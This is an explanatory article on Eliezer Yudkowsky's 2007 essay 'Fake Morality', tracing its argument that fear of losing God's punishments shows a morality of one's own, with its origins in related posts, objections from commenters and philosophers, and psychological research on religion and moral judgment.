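# "Fake Morality": Yudkowsky's argument that fearing a world without God reveals a morality of one's own

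## What does "Fake Morality" say, and why was it written?

*Fake Morality* is a short essay on moral motivation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. He posted it on the group blog Overcoming Bias on 8 November 2007. He attacks an argument he attributes to religious fundamentalists, that there can be no morality without a judge who rewards and punishes, and that without the fear of hell and the hope of heaven, nothing would stop people from murdering each other.

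Yudkowsky answers that the fear itself is evidence against the claim. Someone who dreads a world in which God no longer punishes murder must already object to murder, since nobody dreads a world in which God fails to punish sneezing. That objection does not come from the punishments, so a believer who loses their faith will still have it. "The fear of losing a moral compass is itself a moral compass," he writes, and he tells religious readers that they can simply not do whatever they are afraid God may not punish. He uses a threat against using the bathroom and the ban on pork as comparisons, and ends with two philosophers whose reasons support the opposite of what they advise.

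"Without God I would murder" is a convenient paraphrase of the position Yudkowsky attacks, but it does not appear in the essay, and it changes the claim slightly. His fundamentalists ask what would stop *people* from murdering, and someone can worry that others would murder while feeling sure that they themselves would not.

The fundamentalists' argument conflates two distinct religious ideas. Divine command theory is the view that acts are right or wrong because God commands or forbids them. A divine sanction is a reward or punishment from God, such as heaven or hell, that serves as a motive for acting. A believer can hold that murder is wrong because God forbids it and still obey out of love rather than fear of hell. Yudkowsky's argument applies mainly to sanctions.

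A philosopher of religion objected in the comments that most theistic philosophers, past and present, are not divine command theorists, and that treating reward and punishment as the main reason for obeying God is a caricature. Yudkowsky replied that he had specified "religious fundamentalists", and that sincerely religious people do use the argument. The philosopher answered that many Christian philosophers, the commenter included, consider themselves fundamentalists. Yudkowsky's reply is fair, but it means the essay does not address theists who think that natural reason reveals the moral law, since they never made the argument.

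The bathroom threat comes from Omega, a stock figure in thought experiments. Omega is very powerful, and the reader is meant to take its threats and predictions as reliable. Yudkowsky uses it to pose a threat as certain as God's without the reverence people feel for God.

### A month of prerequisites

Yudkowsky wanted to write *Fake Utility Functions*, a post about people who believe they have found the one simple principle that a superintelligence would need. He had not planned a post about religion. A utility function is a rule that scores every possible outcome by how much an agent prefers it. He planned to publish *Fake Utility Functions* around 1 November 2007 but published it on 6 December.

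Yudkowsky gives a half-comic account of the delay in *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, which he posted about ten hours before the main post. He had wanted an example of people misjudging what a simple goal implies, and the strongest he knew was group selectionism, the idea in biology that evolution favours whatever is good for the group. After a few hours of writing, he noticed that he was still explaining evolution and had not yet mentioned group selectionism. He moved the introductory material into a separate post, and then into several. "The Tragedy of Group Selectionism" appeared on 7 November. After that, each attempt at the main post turned into another prerequisite, among which he lists "Fake Selfishness", "Fake Morality" and "Fake Optimization Criteria". Many more followed, on evolutionary psychology, badly worded wishes and happiness. Yudkowsky calls the episode a demonstration of the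 planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take.

The posting dates support his account. The archive on GreaterWrong (2007), an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong, which now hosts the Overcoming Bias posts, lists "Fake Selfishness" at 2:31 and "Fake Morality" at 21:32 on 8 November, Universal Time. The first went up 19 hours before the second, when it was still the evening of 7 November in America. "Fake Optimization Criteria" followed on 10 November, according to a later LessWrong repost, *Seq Rerun Fake Optimization Criteria*. It describes a related mistake, in which people expect evolution to make predators limit their breeding and live in harmony with their prey, when that harmony is something humans happen to like.

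For years, "Fake Morality" was not part of any of the named series into which readers sorted Yudkowsky's posts. In September 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where he works, asked readers for advice on a planned ebook in *Help us Optimize the Contents of the Sequences eBook*. The request included a list of posts outside the series that were often linked from posts in the series. "Fake Morality" was on that list, with three such links.

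The ebook came out in 2015 as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. It contains 333 blog posts in 26 sequences, and 58 of those posts had not been in a named sequence before. "Fake Morality" is the third of seven essays in the sequence *Fake Preferences*, after "Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)" and "Fake Selfishness". "Fake Utility Functions" comes next, followed by three essays on artificial minds. Rob Bensinger, who wrote the ebook's new introductions, describes the sequence in *Ends* as being about "failed attempts at theories of value".

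That heading suits the essay, though it came more than seven years after the essay was published. "Fake Morality" first appeared in 2007, in the middle of a run of posts about evolution. The book version makes the same argument in almost the same wording, but it calls Omega "it" instead of "he" and no longer specifies the two philosophers' gender.

### What really produced the conclusion?

In the sense used in these titles, a "fake" justification is a reason someone offers for a conclusion they reached in some other way. Yudkowsky set out the idea a week before "Fake Morality" in *Fake Justification*, where his main example is a laptop.

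Suppose a friend buys a gem-studded laptop for $1 million, and you ask how they can justify that when so many people have no laptop at all. The friend replies that the purchase gives work to the laptop maker and its advertising agency, whose staff will buy meals and haircuts, which will stimulate the economy until eventually many people get laptops of their own. But the same money would buy 5,000 laptops at $200 each from One Laptop Per Child, a project that made cheap computers for children in poor countries. That would also employ the people who make the laptops, and it would give laptops directly to people who lack them.

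So the friend's reason, taken seriously, supports a different purchase, and Yudkowsky concludes that it played no part in the decision. The friend thought "Ooh, shiny", and no argument composed afterwards can change that. Yudkowsky draws on his earlier post "The Bottom Line", which held that only the real determinants of a belief can affect whether it is accurate, and he applies the same principle to whether an action achieves its goal. A justification that comes after the decision has no effect unless it starts a new search that could overturn the result. He thinks most dutiful self-criticism doesn't start such a search, and he compares it to free elections in a one-party country.

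The friend can still concede that the laptop was an impulse but say that, on reflection, the aim really is to get laptops to as many people as possible, and no better way of doing it has turned up. Yudkowsky answers that an impulse for shiny things and a search for the best way to help people without laptops are unrelated processes. Since there are a great many ways to spend a million dollars, it would be a remarkable coincidence if both led to the same one.

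This is a good reason for suspicion, but not a refutation. People sometimes reach the right answer for bad reasons, and the argument's strength depends on the two processes being unrelated. They plainly are in the laptop example, but Yudkowsky's other example is weaker. He opens the post with Christians who have stopped believing and now say they revere the Bible for its ethics or literary quality, and he objects that none of them compared it neutrally with other books and found it the best. That may well be true, but a book's literary power can be part of why people came to revere it, in which case it would be no coincidence that a revered book has literary merit. Several commenters defended the Bible as literature, and Yudkowsky conceded that Ecclesiastes is "Wrong, but beautiful" and that the Song of Solomon is real art.

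*Fake Selfishness* applies the same test to a person's whole account of their motives. Yudkowsky recalls meeting a man who proclaimed himself purely selfish and said Yudkowsky should be too. Yudkowsky began by saying that most religious people he met did whatever they wanted and found a religious reason for it. Their scripture might tell them to stone unbelievers, for example, but they wanted to be nice, so they found a justification for being nice. He suspected that believers in selfishness did the same, but the man disagreed.

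Yudkowsky then asked why the man wanted him to be selfish. A purely selfish man should have no concern for a stranger's welfare, and should preach altruism so that he can exploit the people he converts. The man gave a plausible answer, which was that a selfish Yudkowsky would see that it was in his rational interest to play a productive part in the economy, and would not pass laws that infringed on the man's property.

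Yudkowsky pointed out that he was already a libertarian and did not support such laws. Because he thought of himself as an altruist, he had also chosen a job that he expected to benefit many people, including the man, over one that paid more, so converting him to selfishness might well leave the man worse off. He also questioned whether arguing with a stranger was the most selfish use of an afternoon. His main question was whether the man had started out wanting to be selfish and worked out that spreading selfishness would serve him best, or had started out wanting to convert people and looked for a way to call it self-interest. The man granted that Yudkowsky might be right about that last part, and Yudkowsky "marked him down as intelligent".

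A footnote adds some test questions for other people who call themselves selfish:

- Would you give your life to save the human species? For anyone who notices that they belong to the species themselves, the choice is between dying now to save the Earth and living comfortably for one more year before dying along with it.
- Would you rather stub your toe, or have a stranger standing nearby horribly tortured for fifty years? You will never know about the torture, so you cannot plead that the knowledge would upset you.
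- Would you steal a thousand dollars from Bill Gates if nobody, Gates included, could ever find out? This one is for selfish libertarians only.

Each question removes only the selfish reason for behaving well. If the person still wants to behave well, they have a motive other than self-interest. "Fake Morality" uses the same design, but removes God's punishments.

The questions test only whether someone *is* selfish. A person whose answers all show otherwise can still maintain that people *ought* to be selfish and that they themselves fall short of the ideal. The man in the story had claimed both that he was selfish and that everyone should be, and the conversation damages the first claim far more than the second.

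### Means and ends

All of these posts rely on a distinction that Yudkowsky spelled out later that month in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something a person wants only because it leads to something else they want. For example, you pick up your car keys so that you can drive to the supermarket and get chocolate. If you then hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, you put the keys down and don't grieve over the lost chance to hold them.

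English blurs the distinction, since "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin" use the same verb. Yudkowsky therefore describes a very simple decision-maker in which the two kinds of value cannot mix. It has a list of possible actions, a list of possible outcomes, a utility *U* for each outcome, and a probability *P* of each outcome given each action. It picks the action with the highest expected utility:

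EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action), summed over all outcomes.

Suppose the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and she has a 0.9 chance of surviving her pneumonia with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. Giving the penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3, so the decision-maker gives it. Penicillin has no utility of its own, so all of its value comes from the probabilities, which are beliefs about what causes what. Someone who came to believe that penicillin *causes* pneumonia would stop wanting to give it, but would still love their sister as much as before.

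The model also reveals a mistake in a common argument that everyone is selfish. A philosopher says that a mother helps her son only for the happiness of believing that he is well. Asked why she would die pushing him out of the path of a truck, the philosopher says she must have done it for the feeling of importance she attached to the decision. Yudkowsky calls this a type error, the programmer's term for putting one kind of quantity where another belongs. The philosopher first claimed that the *outcomes* the mother values are her own states of mind, and when that failed, switched to the fact that she rated the *action* highest. Every decision-maker in the model rates its chosen action highest, whatever it cares about, so her rating doesn't show whether she is selfish.

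Real people are much messier than the model. Yudkowsky admits that we do not know our own values and can discover them only through "error-prone projects of cognitive archaeology". He usually investigates them by asking questions of the form "Would you do X if Y?", as he did with the selfish man and does with the believer in "Fake Morality".

In the model's terms, suppose a believer refrains from murder only to stay out of hell. Hell has a terrible utility and murder makes hell likely, but murder itself does not appear in the utilities. If God withdraws the threat, only the probability that murder leads to hell changes, and the believer should give up the rule against murder as calmly as the shopper puts down the car keys. If the believer feels dread instead, the believer must care about murder itself or about something else it affects, possibly the believer's own safety.

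## Does fearing the loss of God's threat show an independent morality?

Yudkowsky makes his case in *Fake Morality* in a few sentences. Spread out, it has five steps:

1. If a threat is your only reason for not doing something, you will welcome the end of the threat, or at least not mind it.
2. Religious fundamentalists do mind the idea that God might stop punishing murder. It frightens them.
3. So God's punishment is not their only reason for wanting people not to murder.
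4. Their other reason is a revulsion at murder that does not depend on whether God punishes it.
5. This revulsion will survive a loss of faith, and the former believer can steer by it.

"Fake Morality" supports its opening premise with a thought experiment in which Omega threatens to kill you if you step into a bathroom between 7 and 10 in the morning. If Omega withdrew the threat, you would be relieved and use the bathroom, rather than ask in terror what would keep you out of it. The essay uses sneezing as a neutral case because nobody objects to it in the first place.

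Pork serves as a control because the Hebrew Bible forbids both eating it and murder. If divine punishment were the only thing wrong with either, "what would stop people from eating pork?" should sound as alarming as the same question about murder. Fundamentalists ask only about murder, so something other than the prohibition must make the difference. The comparison fits Jews better than Christians, most of whom think the rule no longer binds them. A believer could also say that God punishes murder more harshly, but that wouldn't explain why the pork question sounds silly instead of just less alarming.

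Yudkowsky's argument seems sound up to the claim that punishment is not the only reason believers object to murder. It is weaker when he identifies the other reason as revulsion at murder. Unlike going to the bathroom, sneezing or eating pork, murder hurts other people, so his comparisons can't distinguish someone who hates murder from someone who just doesn't want to be murdered.

### Two earlier tests

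Since at least Plato, philosophers have imagined removing punishment to see whether people would still act morally. In Book II of the *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a Lydian shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges, who finds a ring that can make him invisible. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon predicts that a just man and an unjust man would both steal and kill if each had such a ring, which would show that people are just only under compulsion. Glaucon is arguing for a view he does not hold, so that Socrates will respond to it. Socrates answers, over most of the remaining dialogue, that justice is good for a just person's soul even if that person has the ring.

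Nobody can run Glaucon's test of what people would do. Yudkowsky's test relies on what believers already feel, which is easier to observe but less directly tied to how they would act. The two tests also remove different penalties. The ring hides its wearer from other people but not from the gods, though Glaucon's brother Adeimantus suggests that sacrifices can appease the gods. If God withdrew the threat of hell, people could still be arrested for their crimes.

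Michael Shermer, an American science writer who founded *Skeptic* magazine, came closer to Yudkowsky's version in *The Science of Good and Evil* (2004). He asks believers what they would do if there were no God, a question he calls a "debate stopper". If they would turn to robbery, rape or murder, Shermer argues, that is an indictment of their character, and nobody should trust them, since they might lose their faith. If they would go on being good, then people can be good without God.

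The question has not ended the debate. Deeper Waters Apologetics, a Christian blog that quotes the passage, accepts the unflattering answer. The blogger writes that human nature is in rebellion against God, so "Remove God and we are free to live as we want", and that this is one reason the gospel is good news. *Why Science Can't Explain Morality*, the Christian Research Institute's review of Shermer's book, rejects the question as meaningless, arguing that without God there would be no beings with rights or intrinsic value to harm.

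Yudkowsky's argument is a stronger reply to the blogger than Shermer's. Someone who regards their own nature as depraved, and wants to be rescued from it, is judging that nature by a standard they already hold. If hell were their only objection to murder, they would think the urge to murder dangerous to act on, but they would have no reason to call it depraved. The blogger also writes that he cannot imagine a world where people consider rape good, and he takes this to show how deeply our moral faculties are built in. He thinks God built them in, and he can accept Yudkowsky's argument without giving up that belief, because the argument requires only that the faculties work without God's threat.

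### What else could the fear be?

The most damaging alternative explanation is that people fear what others would do without God's threat. A commenter on *Fake Morality* pointed out that a neighbour who uses the bathroom more often does you no harm, but one who no longer expects punishment for murder may murder you. People who think religion keeps society safe will object to removing the threat for that reason. If this is all they fear, their fear doesn't reveal a morality of their own, because wanting *others* to refrain from murder gives them no reason to refrain when they could get away with it. Yudkowsky's advice to avoid whatever you are afraid God may not punish wouldn't address their worry, since their own good behaviour doesn't restrain the neighbour.

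The commenters also argued at length about a separate question, whether atheist neighbours are more dangerous. Jacob Stein claimed that atheists copy the morality around them until they gain power, and then kill freely. Yudkowsky replied that Stalin and Hitler imposed beliefs by force, as happens in the Old Testament, instead of debating them. He referred Stein to Sam Harris's *The End of Faith* for the argument that violence follows from holding beliefs on bad evidence.

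Other believers may be afraid of themselves. One commenter suspected that many people who ask what would stop us from murdering mean something like "who will help me overcome the law of the flesh?" Similarly, a recovering alcoholic may dread running out of disulfiram, a drug that makes them ill if they drink. The drug is a threat rather like Omega's, but they value it because they want to stay sober and don't trust themselves to manage it alone.

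This explanation supports Yudkowsky's main conclusion, since people don't dread giving in to a temptation unless they see something wrong with it. But it undermines his advice to religious readers that they can "simply not do" what they are afraid of doing. The alcoholic would dispute "simply", because having a value does not guarantee acting on it. People can be weak-willed, unlike the idealised decision-maker Yudkowsky described later that month, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility. The threat of hell may therefore have helped restrain some people who also sincerely objected to murder.

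A believer might also fear that without God nothing would be truly wrong, however people behaved. A later commenter suggested that "what about murder?" may be a way of asking where morality comes from if not from God, and that taking apart one's central moral system is frightening even for someone who expects to kill nobody. The commenter also distinguished "Thou shalt not murder" from "I do not want to murder". Both lead to not murdering, as does fear of prison, so if the behaviour survives a loss of faith, that doesn't prove that a *moral* reason survived.

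This narrows the conclusion. Caring whether anything is truly wrong doesn't come from punishment, but it might be only a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, which would give little guidance once God was gone. The pork comparison is some evidence against this reading, because someone who cared only about obeying God's commands would have no special reason to pick murder rather than eating pork as the example.

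One commenter attributed such fears to upbringing, telling Yudkowsky that if he had grown up among the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people with a reputation for violence, he would not find murder so horrible, and that people who learned that God abominates morning bathroom visits would come to fear those too. Another commenter doubted this account of the Yanomamö. Many Yanomamö killings are acts of revenge, which suggests that the Yanomamö do find it terrible when one of their own is killed, and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon reported that some leaders deliberately produced too little of certain goods to give their villages an excuse to trade and make alliances.

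Even if the first commenter was right, the origin of a revulsion doesn't make it any less the person's own now, just as people don't forget their native language when the parents who taught it to them die. But if the revulsion began as a childhood taboo, we can conclude only that it may be independent of any present belief in hell, not that it arose independently of religion. It might also fade, or the person might come to disown it, as a former Muslim might feel queasy about bacon but eat it anyway. A former Southern Baptist in the comments said his actions had barely changed since he became an atheist, but he felt that he had lost his compass and was "still walking in the same direction" out of habit.

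A modified thought experiment helps separate some of these explanations. Suppose God tells you privately that he will no longer punish you for murder, though he still forbids it and will still punish anyone else who commits it. You also have Gyges' ring, so you needn't worry about the police.

Suppose God lifts the threat of hell for you alone, and murder remains as wrong as before. If you feared only what your neighbours would do without the threat, you can relax, because they still fear hell. The same is true if you feared that nothing would be truly wrong. If you feared your own weakness, you have reason to worry, and you might beg God to restore the threat. But if you have a firm revulsion at murder and trust yourself to act on it, you probably feel no fear. You still wouldn't murder anyone, whether the revulsion came from a childhood taboo or from careful thought.

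This is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument, because he infers the morality from the fear. Fear is an unreliable sign of a moral objection, since people who are secure in their objection to murder may feel none, and people with no moral objection may feel a lot. A better sign is that you would have no use for an exemption from the rule against murder. By contrast, you would immediately use an exemption from Omega's bathroom rule.

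### What believers might lose besides the threat

The private exemption removes only God's punishments. That matters because God can play at least four roles in a believer's moral life: making acts right or wrong, telling people which are which, punishing wrongdoers, and being someone the believer loves and doesn't want to hurt. Yudkowsky's argument is about punishment as a motive.

Even that role is smaller in some religions than his opening lines suggest. Several commenters objected that, on the usual Protestant view, salvation depends on faith, not conduct. One, with a parent in the British charismatic movement, thought Christians who believe this tend to be more genuinely altruistic than those who expect reward and punishment, because they follow their own conscience. Someone replied that the point could be applied to "rabbinified Judaism" instead.

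Love of God is a different kind of motive from fear of punishment. Selfreferencing, the theist philosopher who accused Yudkowsky of caricature, said that most theistic philosophers see communion with God as the whole point of human existence. Another commenter explained that some of believers' reasons for chastity come from wanting God to be happy rather than sad. If God could take a happiness pill, they would want God to take it. Someone who loses a God they love loses a reason for acting, much as a widower no longer has a reason to cook his wife's favourite meal. Such a believer might dread the loss without ever having been afraid of God.

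Selfreferencing also argued that people who lose their faith may keep a moral sense but reach different moral judgments, which Yudkowsky's reply did not address. The philosopher expected to still think murder wrong after becoming an atheist, but to stop caring much about the sacred and start rejecting traditional teaching on sex. Theists might reasonably worry about such changes. Yudkowsky's advice offers them little protection, because a person who stops fearing that God will leave some act unpunished can no longer use that fear as a guide.

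God might also be a source of information about morality. A commenter whom others addressed as Robin said that if he believed in God, he would treat God's moral opinions as strong but not infinitely persuasive evidence, and would be glad to resolve some of his moral uncertainty that way. The reply was that God's statements count as evidence only if you have reason to think that God is honest and has moral criteria resembling yours. Having created us isn't enough, since natural selection did that too and people don't take moral advice from it. A religious reader added that what we know of God's wishes comes from other people's reports and from private prayer, neither of which is very trustworthy.

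Both replies seem right, but they don't refute Robin's point. An honest God who shared your basic values and knew far more than you do would be an excellent adviser. A believer could fear losing that advice, as a patient who already wants to be healthy fears losing a good doctor.

The remaining role is making acts right or wrong, which is the subject of divine command theory. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't address it. *Since you would be good even if God didn't exist* (2012), a reply to Shermer on the Christian blog Thinking to Believe, distinguishes what makes something true from how we come to know it, so theists can grant that everyone knows murder is wrong while holding that God makes it wrong. Similarly, if a person would hate murder with or without hell, we learn about their motives but not about what makes murder wrong.

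### The Euthyphro dilemma

An older argument does address divine command theory. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks a man who is sure that prosecuting his own father for murder is pious whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. In the modern religious version, which Yudkowsky gives in *By Which It May Be Judged*, the question is whether a thing is good because God commands it, or whether God commands it because it is good.

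If God commands things because they are good, then they were already good. Stephen Law makes this point in *The Philosophy Gym* to an imaginary Mrs Schnapper, who has been arguing against atheism on moral grounds. If God, being infinitely wise, merely recognises what is wrong and tells us, then there is a standard independent of God's will, and atheists can appeal to it too. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post took this position without realising it, arguing that we should follow God's rules because God loves us and knows which rules are best for us. Someone else pointed out that this is the opposite of divine command theory, because it makes God a very good adviser.

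If things are instead good because God commands them, then God could have no moral reason for commanding kindness over cruelty, and murder would have been good if God had commanded it. Calling God good would also mean only that God does as God commands. Shermer (2017), in *If There is No God, is Murder Wrong?*, applies the dilemma to murder. He holds that real moral values exist without needing God to create them, and that people have come to respect these values more widely over time.

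The American philosopher Robert Adams gave the best-known modern defence of divine command theory. In "Divine Command Metaethics Modified Again" (1979), he proposed that wrongness *is* the property of being contrary to the commands of a loving God, in the way that water is H₂O. The claim is about what wrongness is, not what the word means, so atheists can use the word correctly, just as people talked about water for thousands of years without knowing its chemical composition. A command to be cruel for cruelty's own sake would create no obligation, because a god who gave it would not be loving.

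Adams's critics can ask why love should be the qualification, if nothing is good until God commands it. In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), Adams answers that God's commands explain obligation but not goodness. On his view, things are good because they resemble God, who is the standard of goodness. God's commands are then no longer arbitrary, but one can still ask why God's character, rather than some other, should be the standard.

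Adams's theory is compatible with the fear in "Fake Morality". If people can recognise wrongness without knowing what it consists in, as they can recognise water without knowing that it is H2O, then Adams would expect a believer to hate murder even without the threat of hell.

### Beyond God: the stone tablet

In *The Moral Void* (2008), Yudkowsky extends his argument to every external source of morality. He imagines that morality is written into the structure of the universe, on a kind of stone tablet, and that you read it and find the words "Pain Is Good". He asks what you would have *wished* were written there, and suggests that maybe you should just do that.

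Yudkowsky applies the same test as in the bathroom threat, but removes moral authority instead of punishment. You would probably drag a child off the train tracks even if nothing justified it. But some people think that morality is really about spreading one's genes, and Yudkowsky says nobody would bother to do that if it were not moral, because it helps no one and donating all those eggs and sperm wouldn't be much fun.

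He is less reassuring here about people's own moral compass than in "Fake Morality", where he told believers that they had probably been following it all along. He cites a study in which most of the Israeli schoolchildren who were told of the biblical Joshua's massacre approved of it, while few in another group approved when told that a Chinese general had done the same. He calls religion an "off-switch" for morality and warns his readers that they may have one too, perhaps triggered by the word "morality" itself. So a person can feel real revulsion at killing and still set it aside on an authority's word.

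One commenter rejected the tablet argument. If the tablet said that pain is good, the commenter would conclude that the intuition against pain was mistaken, as other intuitions have been, because "morality" means following the true morality. The commenter added that we can't each write our own tablet, since a psychopath could do the same. The point about the psychopath is a good one, because wishing for a rule doesn't make it correct. Yudkowsky's questions reveal what people value without showing that they are right to value it. But the commenter's position requires a willingness to hurt people because a tablet calls for it. Yudkowsky admires the theist who would defy what they believe to be God's will, and choose damnation, to rescue a slave.

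Joel Marks, an American philosopher and atheist, spent years teaching and writing about ethics in the belief that right and wrong need no support from God. In "An Amoral Manifesto" (2010) and "Confessions of an Ex-Moralist" (2011), he explains how he came to think that this belief was also a kind of faith, since it assumed commands that nobody had given. He concluded, like the fundamentalists, that there is no morality without God, and because he believed that God does not exist, he also concluded that there is no morality.

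Marks did not start murdering people when he gave up morality. He had long campaigned against the way farms treat animals, and he carried on, but he stopped calling that treatment wrong. He says instead that he dislikes it very much and wants it to stop, and he tells people what happens to the animals in the hope that they will come to feel the same. He is only one man, reporting on himself after a lifetime of moral habits, but he accepts the fundamentalists' premise and doesn't behave as they would predict. He found that giving up morality made less practical difference than he had expected, and he came to suspect that people had been acting on desire all along, whatever moral language they used.

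## What does the evidence say about morality without divine authority?

Opinion on whether morality requires belief in God varies widely by country. Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries about this in 2025. Evans (2026) reported in *In the U.S. and other countries, fewer people now say it's necessary* that 68% of Americans said people don't need to believe in God to be moral and have good values. In Indonesia, 99% said belief in God is necessary, as did 94% of Kenyans and 85% of Indians, but only 10% of Swedes.

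The share of Americans who thought belief in God was necessary for morality fell from 57% in 2007 to 31% in 2025. Pew moved from telephone to online polling in between, but that probably explains little of the fall, since the results differed by only three points when Pew used both methods in September 2019. In India, the share rose from 70% in 2013 to 85%.

These figures don't measure how many people hold the view Yudkowsky attacks. In Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026), people chose whichever of two statements came closer to their view, and neither statement mentions punishment. Someone might choose "necessary" because they think only the fear of hell keeps people from crime, because they think nobody can be good without God's help, or because they count worship as a moral duty, so that atheists fail automatically. A divine command theorist could choose "not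 necessary", since an atheist can do what God commands without knowing where the commands come from.

Many believers think people can be moral without believing in God. About 83% of Poles believe in God, but only 16% think this belief is necessary for morality, so most Poles apparently believe in God and think atheists can be good.

### Would stealing be wrong if God had never forbidden it?

A more direct way to test Yudkowsky's claim is to ask believers whether an act would still be wrong if God had not forbidden it. Nucci and Turiel (1993), in *God's Word, Religious Rules, and Their Relation to Christian and Jewish Children's Concepts of Morality*, asked 64 Amish-Mennonite children aged 10 to 16, then 64 Conservative and 32 Orthodox Jewish children. The children considered moral rules, such as the rule against stealing, and religious rules with no obvious moral content. They generally thought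 the moral rules also applied to people outside their religion and did not depend on God's word. Another 64 children, all Dutch Reform Calvinists, considered whether God's command could make a harmful act right.

Kunzman (2003), in *Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education*, gives figures from the interviews, which Nucci later discussed in a book. Over 90% of the children said that moral transgressions were wrong even for people with no religious rule against them. The act being hurtful or unjust accounted for 75% of the Jewish children's reasons for their judgments, but only 40% of the Mennonites'.

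The boldest question was whether stealing would be right if God had commanded it. Psychologists usually cite this research as showing that children say no, but Kunzman, an education researcher, finds the answers in Nucci's transcripts ambiguous. Ten-year-old Cathy said stealing is wrong because it hurts people, but would be acceptable if God said so. When asked whether killing would be all right if God were a different kind of God, 17-year-old Faith replied, "That changes the whole thing. So, I don't know." Kunzman thinks her confusion is reasonable. Christians and Jews usually believe God is good by definition, so the interviewer was in effect asking her to imagine that her God did not exist.

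Kunzman concludes that these children's morality is only "weakly" independent of religion. They can tell right from wrong without a command from God, but they give God's commands a lot of weight when there are any. Weak independence is enough for Yudkowsky's argument, because someone who loses their faith stops believing that God forbade stealing but doesn't come to believe that God commands it. The interviews don't fully test his case, though, since a child who imagines that God never mentioned stealing may still assume that God would punish thieves.

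Research in India provides a better version of the pork argument, because many Hindus still observe their religion's ban on beef. Srinivasan, Kaplan and Dahl (2018), in *Reasoning About the Scope of Religious Norms*, interviewed 100 Hindu and Muslim children aged 9 to 15 in Gujarat, a region with a history of violence between the two groups. Most of the Hindu children thought Muslims could eat beef, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Children in India exhibit religious tolerance, study finds* (2018). But 95% of all the children said hitting people is not okay, and most thought it would be wrong even if a god permitted it. So the children distinguished a rule of their own religion from a rule against harming people, as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

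Believers differ on whether their religious rules are moral rules. Levine, Rottman and colleagues (2021), in *Religious Affiliation and Conceptions of the Moral Domain*, object that Nucci's method assumes moral rules are the ones no authority can change. They instead asked adults which of their own judgments were moral. Jewish participants did not count their religious rules as moral, but Mormon and Muslim participants did, and Hindu participants did not seem to make the same kind of distinction. A Muslim who sees the ban on pork as a moral matter might find "what would stop people from eating pork?" a serious question. That needn't conflict with the Indian results, because a moral rule can bind only some people, as a promise binds only the person who made it.

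### Could God make cruelty right?

Other experiments test whether people think God could change morality, a question close to the Euthyphro dilemma. Adults have given conflicting answers. In a 2018 conference abstract, *People's (inconsistent) attitudes about foundational moral beliefs*, Madeline Reinecke and Zachary Horne reported that people think it impossible for a basic moral wrong to become right, yet also say that God could make it right. But in *Immutable morality*, a preprint they last edited in December 2018, they reported two experiments in which people said that even God could not make some wrong acts right. The same people thought God could make physically and even logically impossible things happen. Because the same researchers reported such different results in one year, neither result is strong evidence on its own.

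Reinecke and Solomon (2023), in *Children Deny that God Could Change Morality*, asked 129 American children aged 4 to 9 a similar question. Over a video call, each child heard about pairs of people who disagreed, for example about whether it is okay to stomp on someone's foot really hard, and chose the person they agreed with. The experimenter then asked whether God could make the opposite true, and how sure the child was. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (very sure that God couldn't) to 8 (very sure that God could), with a midpoint of 4.5.

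Some of the disagreements were about moral claims that nearly all the children accepted, like the one about stomping. Others were about controversial moral claims, such as whether it is okay to steal food for a hungry person, or about physical facts, such as whether germs are smaller than houses. On the widely accepted moral claims, both the 4- to 6-year-olds and the 7- to 9-year-olds scored well below the midpoint, so on average they denied that God could change them.

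The younger children also denied that God could change physical facts, and their scores for the three kinds of claim were not reliably different. The older children scored close to the midpoint on physical facts, and were much surer that God couldn't make stomping okay than that God couldn't make germs bigger than houses. So only the older group treated morality as especially hard to change. The younger children may just have thought that God's powers were limited.

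The children may also have answered a different question from the one they were asked. A child who says that God *couldn't* make stomping okay may mean that God is good and never *would*. Reinecke and Solomon think this is unlikely, partly because older children, who should have learned more about God's goodness, gave similar answers to younger ones about the widely accepted moral claims. But they didn't ask the children to explain their answers, and they acknowledge that their experiment can't settle the matter. Even if the children meant that God wouldn't, they were using their own sense of right and wrong to predict what God would do.

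All this research is about what people judge to be wrong. It supports Yudkowsky's claim that believers' objections to harm don't rest entirely on God's word, but it doesn't show that those objections are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* criticises some psychologists, including Nucci, for writing as though they had shown a judgment to be true when they had shown only that it was a moral one. The interviews also don't show how the children would behave if they stopped believing.

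### What do people keep when they leave religion?

Yudkowsky predicts that people who lose their faith will keep their moral direction. The largest relevant studies compare people who are religious now, people who used to be, and people who never were. *Religious residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2021) reports three such studies, with 3,071, 1,626 and 31,604 people, from the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. Formerly religious people differed from both other groups in how they thought, felt and behaved. In the largest study, people who had left religion were still relatively likely to do things like volunteering.

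*Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) extends the comparison to five "moral foundations", a standard list of moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In samples of 312 and 957 people, support for these foundations was highest among currently religious people, lower among formerly religious people and lowest among never religious people. A third study had 2,071 participants.

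The staircase fits Yudkowsky's prediction that former believers keep much of their morality, but "religious residue" is a different explanation from his. He thinks they keep it because it never depended on God's punishments, whereas residue is an after-effect of religion. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a poster about a survey of 1,304 American adults, describes the residue hypothesis as saying that religion's influence gradually fades after people leave. Any moral attitude that fades in this way depended on religion, though not necessarily on the fear of hell. The best candidates for Yudkowsky's independent morality are attitudes that all three groups share, such as an objection to murder, but a study of differences between the groups is badly suited to finding them.

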